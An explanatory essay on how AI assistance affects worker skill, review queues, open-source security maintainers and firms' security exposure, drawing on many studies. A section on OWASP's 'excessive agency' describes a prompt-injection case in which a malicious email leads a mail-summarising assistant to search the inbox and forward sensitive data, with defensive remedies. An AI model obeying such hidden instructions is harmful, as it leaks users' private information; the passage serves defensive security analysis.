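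Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spreads the habits of the best agents. If so, a novice who copies its suggestions is in effect copying a good colleague and needs little judgement to benefit, while a top agent who does the same is copying somebody slightly worse than herself. This matches the column of the table in which the AI is right 90% of the time. Running a business is more like the 40% column, because much of the advice is wrong for any particular shop and the owner has to work out which parts.

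*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment that compared both kinds of task within one profession. In it, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half developed an idea for a new product through 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. The other half analysed a business problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong.

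| Business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Consultants with AI worked faster and wrote more coherent reports, but they were wrong more often. A manager who judged the reports by their prose would have preferred the worse ones. Advice on prompting seems to have reduced accuracy further, although the drop from 71% to 60% could be due to chance (about 1.8 standard errors). The researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that an AI can do and tasks that it can't, even when both look equally hard to a person. These consultants were highly skilled and the problem was typical of their work, yet many of them did not notice that the AI couldn't do it.

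Because the researchers chose a task on which GPT-4 would fail, the experiment shows that AI can mislead experts but not how often it does so in ordinary work. Later models can also do many things that GPT-4 could not. The customer support, Kenyan and consulting studies differ in much besides the quality of the AI's answers, including country, pay and the length of the trial. Users' ability to tell good output from bad could explain the results of all three, but none of them isolates it as the cause. Aouad and colleagues cite other studies that also fit this explanation. In one, workers with more experience of a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately, and in another, stronger students gained more from AI in a university debating competition.

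The consultants and the weaker Kenyan business owners were given AI for too wide a range of tasks, and a stronger model might well have served them better. A consultant with access to AI only for the product tasks would have kept the gains and avoided the losses. But someone has to know which tasks AI will help with, and the people using it often don't. The Kenya research team recommends tighter guardrails for less experienced users and says that most people will get more from AI on narrow tasks such as summarising documents. David Holtz, a member of the team, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might supply the missing judgement. The AI mentor cost only a few dollars per owner, so adding a coach would remove much of its price advantage.

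### Experts who lost time

Even a user who can spot bad output has to spend time doing it. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own large code repositories. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, notes that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the code they kept. The AI lacked information about the projects' undocumented history and missed requirements such as compatibility with older versions.

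These developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions, so blind trust doesn't explain the result. But they mistakenly believed that AI had made them 20% faster, AI Frontiers reports. People can evidently judge individual suggestions fairly well without noticing how long the judging takes. Developers who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to use it less, so free disposal, the option to leave the tool unused, didn't protect them.

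METR said in a February 2026 update that AI was probably speeding developers up by then rather than slowing them down, but that it couldn't measure the gain reliably because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. The study's more lasting lesson is that users' own reports are poor evidence of whether a grant has helped them.

### What practice with AI does to skill

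So far, this section has treated the user's skill as fixed. But people learn by doing, so a user who hands her work to AI may lose the knowledge she needs to check it. The evidence includes studies of people learning a new skill and of people who already had one.

In the largest trial on learning, by Bastani and colleagues, an unrestricted AI tutor lowered maths students' exam scores. The students had only four 90-minute sessions, so the trial shows that AI can slow learning within a few sessions, but not whether the students would have caught up or fallen further behind.

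In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a smaller randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17 points lower on a follow-up test of concepts, code reading and debugging, and were not significantly faster. Aouad and colleagues report that developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its code by hand kept more of the learning. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been keener learners. The test also came directly after one short session and measured what developers failed to learn, not the loss of a skill they already had.

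Budzyń and colleagues examined whether 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres lost skill after the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of 21%. Missing such a growth can be fatal. But the study covered about 1,400 examinations and had no control group, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some or all of the fall. The result is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes skill within three months.

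AI can also teach. Both versions of *Generative AI at Work* report signs that support agents learned from their AI assistant, and the later one finds that international agents' English became more fluent. Aouad and colleagues cite classroom studies in which personalised examples helped students learn. How a user uses the help seems to matter more than whether she has it. An agent sees an example of good work when she reads a good reply before sending it, but a student who copies an answer skips the step she was supposed to practise.

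### How AI can help at every skill level and still lower output

Aouad and colleagues show that AI assistance can help every individual worker and still harm the group by slowing learning. They add several skill levels to the model of effort and AI assistance described in the previous section. A worker moves up a level at a rate λ(e), which rises with her effort e, and drops a level through forgetting at a fixed rate μ. The AI always works, so more assistance never lowers a worker's output at any given skill level.

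A version with two skill levels shows what goes wrong. Output is the square root of total input, which is the sum of skill, AI assistance and effort. Beginners have a skill of 0 and skilled workers a skill of 3. A worker counts each unit of effort as a loss of 0.5 units of output, so she adds effort until her total input reaches 1. Skilled workers are already past that point, so they add none. Beginners become skilled at the rate λ = 0.1 + 0.9e, where e is their effort, and skilled workers forget at the rate μ = 0.25. In the long run, the two flows balance, so the skilled share of workers is λ/(λ + μ).

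| AI assistance | Beginner's effort | Beginner's output | Skilled worker's output | Share skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 80% | 1.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 69% | 1.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 57% | 1.53 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 29% | 1.29 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 29% | 1.65 |

Output never falls in either column as assistance increases. But average output drops by 19% when assistance goes from zero to one unit, because most of the workers are now beginners. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group can reverse when the groups are combined, if their sizes change. With two units of assistance, beginners have no effort left to withdraw, and average output rises above its level without AI.

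Theorem 1 of Aouad and colleagues gives general conditions under which output rises and then falls as assistance increases. It covers ranges of assistance in which workers at one skill level still make an effort and those at the next level up don't. Forgetting must be fast enough, and assistance must reduce learning proportionally faster than it widens the output gap between the two levels. At the top of the range in the example, the rate of learning falls at 900% of its current value per unit of assistance, while the output gap widens at only 25%. The forgetting condition is easy to meet here, since any rate above about 0.003 is enough. With different production and learning functions, the conditions may not hold, and output then never falls.

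The workers in the example also harm themselves. Their average payoff, net of the cost of effort, falls from 1.49 with no AI to 1.29 with one unit. In the previous section, employers and patients bore most of the loss from reduced effort. Here, each worker gains on today's task but loses on later ones because she ignores the future value of practice. Aouad and colleagues find that output can still fall when workers plan ahead, but these workers are no worse off by their own valuation because they can leave AI unused (free disposal).

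It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to real jobs. Aouad and colleagues think it fits advanced or newly acquired skills better than basic ones, which people seldom forget. But they do not measure how fast workers forget or how strongly learning responds to effort. They also assume that AI affects learning only by replacing effort. If an assistant teaches beginners, as it may have done in customer support, the share of skilled workers could rise with assistance. The paradox also disappears if promotion from one level to the next doesn't depend on effort.

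In another model, Aouad and colleagues combine changing skill with an unreliable AI and let workers differ in AI literacy, meaning the ability to evaluate the AI's output. Above a certain level of assistance, the workforce can split into a high-skilled group and a low-skilled one, with few people in between. Workers who start out skilled put in more effort and learn more, while the others rely on the AI and lose skill. Otis and colleagues found a widening gap in a trial in Kenya, but they measured business results over two months, so the trial neither confirms nor refutes a long-run split in skill.

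### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more alarming claim, that human capability collapses once AI passes a critical level. They borrow the name from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. Their model follows human capability H, the share of work D that people delegate, and AI capability K, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

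dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄].

In the first equation, people learn at rate α on the work they still do and forget at rate β on the work they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate more, as measured by the average, D̄. Delegation lowers people's capability, which makes the AI look better by comparison and encourages more delegation.

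Park and colleagues simulated a population of such people with AI capability ranging from 0.50 to 0.99. Human capability settled above 0.80 when the AI was below 0.80, but it was 0.594 with the AI at 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85 because the curve is steepest there. Without random variation, the equations have no tipping point below K = 1, so the threshold depends on chance fluctuations in the simulation that push people into dependence.

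Several of the numbers behind this result are choices, not measurements.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks the AI can do | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Social pressure to delegate (δ) | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Background rate of AI failure | 5% | Assumed |
| Ability to relearn from nothing (ε) | 0.01 | Assumed |
| Forgetting rate (β) | 0.01 to 0.10 in the sensitivity test | Range chosen by Park and colleagues; separate estimates for four fields fit one observation each |

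Park and colleagues acknowledge that the four estimates of forgetting do not test their model, because a model with one adjustable number can fit any single observation. Some of the observations are also weak. Park and colleagues treat the finding that 38% of airline pilots failed a test of awareness as a 38% loss of capability, and a correlation between satnav use and spatial memory as a loss of about 30%. They say that the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but one is per session, one per week and two per month, so the comparison has little meaning. The threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the main parameters, so the result is stable within the model, but this does not show that the model describes people.

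The paper's broadest test uses maths scores from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explains 95% of the variation with three parameters, and it does better on statistical criteria than simpler curves with many more parameters. But the test uses internet access and use as a proxy for delegation to AI, and nearly all the data predate ChatGPT. Scores fell by 5.6% over two decades, which could have many causes, and such a gradual decline can't show whether a sharp drop would follow.

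The paper's measure of AI capability averages scores on four exam and coding tests, relative to human experts. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real and these tests measured the right thing, human capability would now be heading for collapse in the fields that use such models heavily. The collapse could take decades in a field where people forget slowly, so its absence so far doesn't refute the model. However, high scores on medical and bar exams don't mean that an AI can do 96% of what a doctor or lawyer does.

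The claim that the loss would be almost irreversible depends heavily on ε. At H = 0, people relearn at a rate of αε even if they delegate nothing, so an ε ten times larger would make early recovery ten times faster. Schools routinely teach children who know no algebra to use it, which suggests that ε = 0.01 is too pessimistic wherever teachers and textbooks survive. That value may be more realistic for a craft whose last practitioners have retired.

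Even if the simulation is right about capability, people would not necessarily be worse off, because an AI at 0.95 might do the work better than they ever did. The harm would come when the AI failed, its owner withdrew it, or nobody could tell that its answers were wrong. Under Theorem 1, by contrast, output falls while the AI is working perfectly.

Park and colleagues predict that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI would preserve 92% more capability than in their baseline simulation. Nearly doubling a low baseline may still leave people with little skill, and the prediction depends on all the assumptions in the table. The trial by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence that limits on AI can protect learning. Its tutor gave hints, and users had the AI for every exercise.

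## When AI output exceeds the capacity to review it

Even a reviewer who has lost none of her skill has limited time. If AI lets her colleagues produce twice as much work, she must either let the extra work wait or review it less closely. People often check AI output less carefully because it seems reliable, but a reviewer who distrusts all of it can still run out of time.

### A queue with one reviewer

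Suppose that one reviewer can handle 10 items a day on average, and that λ items a day arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, in which review times also vary at random (with an exponential distribution), the mean time between an item's arrival and its clearance is

1/(10 − λ) days.

| Items arriving per day | Mean time to clear an item | Items waiting or under review | Total delay that one more item causes to others |
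|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 | 2 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 | 38 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 | 990 days |
| 12 | No limit | Grows by about 2 a day | No limit |

Delays build up before the reviewer is fully busy, because items arrive in bunches and she can't use a quiet Monday to review what arrives on Tuesday. The figures depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day, the mean time at 9.9 arrivals a day would be about 5 days instead of 10.

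When 9.9 items arrive a day, someone who submits an item waits 10 days for it and adds a combined 990 days to other people's waits. She has little reason to hold back, since others bear nearly all of the delay.

Extra AI output can do good even if it slows the queue, because the reviewer clears more items. Suppose that she used to get 8 items a day, 2 of them urgent, and that AI adds 1.9 routine ones. An urgent item now takes 10 days instead of half a day. If each extra item gains her employer v and each day's delay to an urgent item loses it c, the employer gains 1.9v a day and loses 2 × 9.5 × c = 19c. If we ignore delays to routine work, the extra output does more harm than good when v is less than 10c. That is likely if the urgent items are repairs to a system that is leaking customers' data and the extra ones are cosmetic improvements. If nothing is urgent, the extra output probably does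 some good despite the delays.

The obvious remedy is to review urgent items first. If the reviewer can recognise them without spending time on it and drops everything else when one arrives, urgent items wait only for other urgent items. They clear in 1/(10 − 2) of a day, or an eighth, however many routine items there are. With 9.9 arrivals a day in total, routine items take 12.5 days instead of 10, which seems a small drawback.

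But recognising an urgent item takes time too. Suppose that sorting takes a fiftieth of a day per item, a fifth as long as a full review. With 12 arrivals a day, the reviewer spends 24% of her time sorting and 20% on urgent items, leaving time for 5.6 routine reviews. With 40 arrivals, sorting and urgent items fill her whole day, and beyond that even urgent items pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes a similar limit. A special pathway for some submissions has its own capacity, and a second queue forms if too many people use it. Discarding the surplus also requires sorting, because she has to know which items are surplus.

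Reviewers seldom let a queue grow for ever. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who choose which AI outputs to check and become more selective as the queue grows, because every minute of checking delays the tasks behind it. Overload then leads to more missed errors but less delay than checking everything would, so a manager who watches only turnaround times may not notice the overload.

### A company that doubled its output of code

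In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

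| | Before the increase | By early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Time within which 90% of requests with written comments were merged | 63 hours | 73 hours (peak 114) |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company met its target in the tenth month. AI doesn't account for the whole increase, since developers chose when to start using it. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised each user's output about 1.5 times.

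The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Merging times across the company rose during 2025 and then recovered, but only because more changes skipped a full human review. Changes that still got a full review took longer to merge than before. Selection may explain some of that delay, if reviewers saved their comments for the hardest changes.

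The data on quality are evidence against harm. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were busier overall, but not disproportionately with bug fixes. The researchers acknowledge that these are weak measures. More lenient reviewers will approve more changes whatever their quality, and merge and reversal rates don't measure outages, security flaws or how hard code is to maintain. The study gives good evidence that people checked less but little that this did damage, and some of the lost reviews may have had little value.

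Reviewers also seem to be giving code less attention elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests with no trace of AI, even though the share of these that got a human review stayed at about 80%. If the same people review both kinds of code, more AI code would probably leave them less attention for human code, though undetected AI use could explain part of the fall.

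### Code that never reaches a user

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to examine whether the extra code led to more software being released and used. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

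Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production with equal weights, this gives

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI output, H is human effort and Y is the finished product. Starting from A = H = 1, doubling A raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%.

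The formula has no term for the delay that extra code causes to other code, so more AI output never lowers Y. Releases also rose in the data, which is a gain. Unused code wastes money and effort, but it harms other work only if it takes up reviewers' time or somebody's budget. Demirer and colleagues can infer quality only from ratings and downloads, so they can't rule out that the extra releases were worse. Of these coding results, the longer waits for full reviews at the company with the doubling target look most like harm from congestion, but the increase was modest, from 63 to 73 hours.

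### Security flaws that people can't fix fast enough

Delay is more dangerous when the item awaiting review is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. Many vulnerabilities are in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Banks and phone makers depend on this software, but only a few volunteers may maintain a given project. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers privately and, by convention, publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Waiting is also becoming riskier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation.

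With a deadline of this kind, a small increase in workload can create a large risk. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and receives λ reports a month. In the queue model, the share of flaws still unfixed three months after being reported is e^(−3(10 − λ)). This is 5% with 9 reports a month, 22% with 9.5 and 74% with 9.9.

Anthropic has used its Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source code for flaws. It publishes a running count, which was copied to the Openwall security mailing list in May (Openwall, 2026).

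| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, total reports grew by about 21 a day and total patches by about 3. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, Anthropic probably missed some patches that maintainers released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Recent reporting can't fully explain the November gap, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch five months later. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company later removed duplicates from its totals, so the May figure may be too high. Maintainers also decide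 not to fix some real but minor flaws, so not every unpatched flaw is overdue.

Most of the models' output never reached a maintainer. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by November, of which outside security firms had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those examined. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Holding findings back spares maintainers but leaves the flaws in the software. The security company VulnCheck found 18 that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

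Maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, say in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that they received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receive as many as 70. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A false report takes about as much expert time as a true one, and sometimes more, because it can be harder to prove that nobody can exploit something than to confirm that someone can. Prioritising urgent reports saves little time when sorting reports takes as long as reviewing them.

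Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. These requests are the most direct evidence of excess, since they came from people who wanted their software to be secure.

Evidence from curl, a widely used data transfer tool, points the other way. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he described the result as "fine" and called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers apparently noticed no damage from the pause, but one quiet month is a poor test of how harmful delay would be for a rare, severe flaw.

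Projects can also discourage reports by no longer paying for them. curl had already ended its bug bounty, a scheme that pays for valid reports, because it attracted poor and fabricated ones. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source scheme on 1 October 2026 for similar reasons, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Without a bounty, people have less reason to submit large numbers of reports, but also less reason to look for serious flaws.

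### A head start for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners who build or maintain critical software, but not to the public, so that the partners could fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the programme as help for maintainers who were under more stress than ever.

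Early access worked best for organisations that could act on what they found. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that this took more than 100 developers about two months. The pseudonymous pancake maintains radare2, a program analysis tool, largely alone and as a hobby. He also had early access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme and fixed everything it found.

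The head start helps only if maintainers fix the flaws before it ends. At their pace between May and November, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even with no new reports. This estimate is crude, since hundreds of projects work in parallel and some flaws need no patch. But Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Restricting access limits who can use such a model for attacks, but not how many reports a few authorised users send to maintainers.

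None of this makes the programme harmful on balance. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, and attackers with similar models might have found them anyway. Reporting them would make software less safe only if it displaced more urgent work or if the flaws were published before they were patched. Anthropic's totals show that maintainers have fixed hundreds of flaws. They also show overload and delay, but they can't establish whether either condition was met.

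### Can AI also sort and fix the flaws?

AI can increase a reviewer's capacity as well as her workload. If she receives 9.5 items a day and can handle 10, doubling both numbers cuts the average time from an item's arrival to its completion from two days to one. Congestion gets worse only if AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up dealing with them.

The experience of radare2 supports this reply, with qualifications. In October 2026, pancake applied for a free scan by Anthropic, and two weeks later he received 372 reports. He spotted no false positives among them. With several AI coding tools and paid time from his employer, he fixed about 200 in four days. But the patches that came with the reports often needed reworking, because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left similar bugs nearby. He also used AI to look for related flaws, which added to his work by turning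 the 372 reports into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates. He checked every new finding by hand.

Sorting AI findings before anyone contacts a maintainer may help more. *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, describes a test by Microsoft and GitHub on six open-source projects. Their AI system flagged 9,791 possible problems. Automated sorting and human specialists reduced these to 99 reports, each with a proposed fix, and maintainers had dealt with 55 of them (56%) by 15 November. The figure for Anthropic's reports was 12%, although the projects and the flaws were different.

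Companies that own the code they scan have an easier time fixing it. Anthropic reported that users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and explained that these users were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Volunteers often lack money for this work. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools are adding review work to projects without reliable funding. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes its Secure Open Source Fund, which offers some projects money, expert guidance and AI tools. Maintainers who have AI tools but no paid time still have to do the checking in their spare time.

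## When an AI system has more access than its deployer can secure

A deployer with too few reviewers can let an AI system act without approving each action, but must then give it the access and authority to do so. A clinic's assistant can answer general questions about flu without patient records. It has to read a patient's file to summarise her history, change the calendar to book her an appointment, and hold some of a doctor's authority to renew her prescription. Each added permission saves the staff more work but increases the damage an intruder or a mistake could do. A fault in prescription renewals could send the wrong drug to hundreds of patients, whereas a wrong answer about flu misleads one person.

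Nobody would let a system renew prescriptions if it usually got them wrong, but a deployer might let a more capable one do so. Better AI can therefore lead a deployer to accept more authority exposure, with wider access and more power to act, even though the model is less likely to make a mistake.

### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines "excessive agency" as the weakness that lets an AI system do damage when its language model produces an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The model may have made something up, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in a message it reads (prompt injection).

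OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. A malicious email could make it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The table shows how the three causes of excessive agency apply to this assistant.

| Cause | What is wrong with the mail assistant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality (tools the task does not need) | Its mail tool can send messages as well as read them | Use a tool that can only read |
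| Excessive permissions (rights the task does not need) | Its login to the mail account allows sending | Use a read-only login |
| Excessive autonomy (high-impact actions without a separate check) | It sends messages without asking | Make the user press "send" |

Any one of these remedies would stop the assistant from forwarding the mail on its own, and none of them makes its summaries worse. The assistant doesn't need to send mail to summarize it, so almost nothing is lost by removing that power. An assistant that answers mail does need it, which makes that assistant harder to secure. The user can still approve each message, but then she has to read them all.

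Security practitioners have become more worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking partly reflects opinion. OWASP (2026) describes the edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents, but prompt injection came first even though incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the explanation that few such attacks succeed because companies work hard to prevent them. The low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the risk.

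### A model in which better AI lowers profit

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy an AI system (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d). The system's capability is θ. The firm's readiness to use it, which includes things like well-organised workflows, is μ. The severity of a breach is λ, which is lower if the firm has good internal barriers that contain an intruder. The firm's expected profit is

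profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d.

The first term is the value of the AI's work, and α²/2 is the growing cost of reorganising the firm around it. The chance of a breach, α/(α + d), rises with deployment α and falls with security spending d. A breach costs λαθ, which depends on capability because Choi assumes that a firm with weak controls gives a more capable system proportionally more authority exposure.

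For a given level of deployment, one more unit of security spending cuts the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm keeps spending until this saving falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. That gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1),

as long as λθ is greater than 1. (Otherwise defence never repays its cost, and the firm spends nothing on it.) The chance of a breach is then 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Putting both into the profit formula leaves

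profit = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2.

If the bracket is positive, the best deployment is equal to it:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

and the firm's profit is half the square of α*. The table works this out for λ = 4 and μ = 5.

| AI capability (θ) | Best deployment | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Loss if breached | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 12 | 4.5 |
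| 4 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 17% | 108 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6 | 42 | 12.5% | 384 | 18 |

When capability (θ) rises from 1 to 4, the firm uses AI less and earns less than half as much. An extra unit of capability always adds 1 to the value of each unit of deployment, but it also adds √(λ/θ) to that unit's security cost, which includes both defence and expected losses. With λ at 4, this added cost is 2 when θ is 1, 1 when θ is 4 and two thirds when θ is 9. Profit therefore falls until θ reaches λ and rises afterwards.

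The recovery depends on how well defence works. As the stakes rise, the firm defends itself better, so its security costs grow more slowly than the value of the AI. If it could not defend itself, those costs would grow four times as fast as the value in this example, and the firm would stop using AI at a capability of about 1.7. Choi takes his formula for the chance of a breach from the theory of contests, not from data on breaches, so the predicted recovery is less certain than the predicted fall.

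Capability levels with the same average profit can also differ greatly in risk. The firm earns 4.5 on average with a capability of either 1 or 9, but a breach leaves it with a loss of 1.5 at a capability of 1 and 85.5 at a capability of 9. Many firms would not survive the larger loss. Choi notes that capability would reduce deployment over a wider range if firms disliked risk.

### Who loses from the upgrade

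The firm in this example always does better with AI than without it, since it could choose to deploy none and earn nothing. The stronger system at θ = 4 is excessive for the firm but does it no net harm. It can still do net harm once everyone affected is counted, because a breach may also expose customers and business partners.

Suppose outsiders lose half as much as the firm does from each breach. Subtracting their expected losses from the firm's profit leaves 1.5 at a capability of 1, −2 at 4, −4.5 at 9 and −6 at 16. Upgrading from 4 to 16 multiplies the firm's profit by nine but lowers the total from −2 to −6. Under Choi's formula for a regulator who can limit deployment but not improve the firm's defences, the best limits would be 2 units of deployment at a capability of 1, none at 4 or 9, and 2 at 16. He prefers rules that require better internal barriers, because these reduce the damage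 without giving up the benefits of the AI.

A firm that can keep its old system avoids the fall in profit. If its system has a capability of 1 and a developer offers one with a capability of 4, the firm can decline and go on earning 4.5. It gains from upgrading only when the new system's capability is above 9. Its profit therefore stays level at first and then rises, as the free-disposal argument predicts. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap", although the firm is making the better of its two choices. It loses the profit it could have made from the new system with stronger controls.

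Not every firm is free to refuse an upgrade. Choi points out that competition may push firms to accept one they otherwise wouldn't. Developers also withdraw old models, and a supplier may add new AI features to software that already has wide access to a company's files.

Choi illustrates the model with the average cost of a data breach in four industries. He sets λ to 1 for the global average of $4.88 million, which gives 0.71 for retail and 2.00 for healthcare. In the model, retailers then accept an upgrade in capability from 0.5 to 2, and healthcare firms refuse it. But the benchmark is arbitrary, as he acknowledges. If he had set healthcare to 1 instead, better AI would never reduce deployment in any of the four industries, so the exercise doesn't show that hospitals are better off with weaker AI.

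### Does exposure really grow with capability?

The fall in profit depends on how fast exposure grows as AI improves. Choi gives a more general formula in which exposure is θ raised to a power γ, and the table shows its results for the same firm.

| How exposure grows | Best deployment at θ = 1 | At θ = 4 | At θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to capability (γ = 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| With the square root of capability (γ = ½) | 3 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
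| Not at all (γ = 0) | 3 | 6 | 11 |

With square-root growth, the firm gains from every upgrade in the table. The argument therefore requires evidence that stronger systems tend to get much more access, not just somewhat more. Choi says that no dataset records how much authority organisations give to AI systems of different capability. He cites surveys that are consistent with his assumption, but they support it less than his summary suggests.

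He writes that 74% of organisations give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, more privileges than necessary. The figure matches one in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), which reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. In that survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, including 53% who agreed only "somewhat". Nobody checked the agents' actual permissions. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

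Choi also says that only 22% of organisations apply their access rules to agents consistently. In the survey, 22% answered "very consistently" and another 32% answered "mostly consistently", for a total of 54%.

When asked more specifically how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% of organisations said often, 33% said sometimes, 29% said rarely or never, and 19% didn't know. Baron attributes much of the excess access to borrowed identities, since 31% of organisations let agents work under an employee's login. If an accountant can open the payroll, an agent that files invoices under her login can open it too. This is good reason to think that many agents have more access than they need, but the access they inherit this way doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

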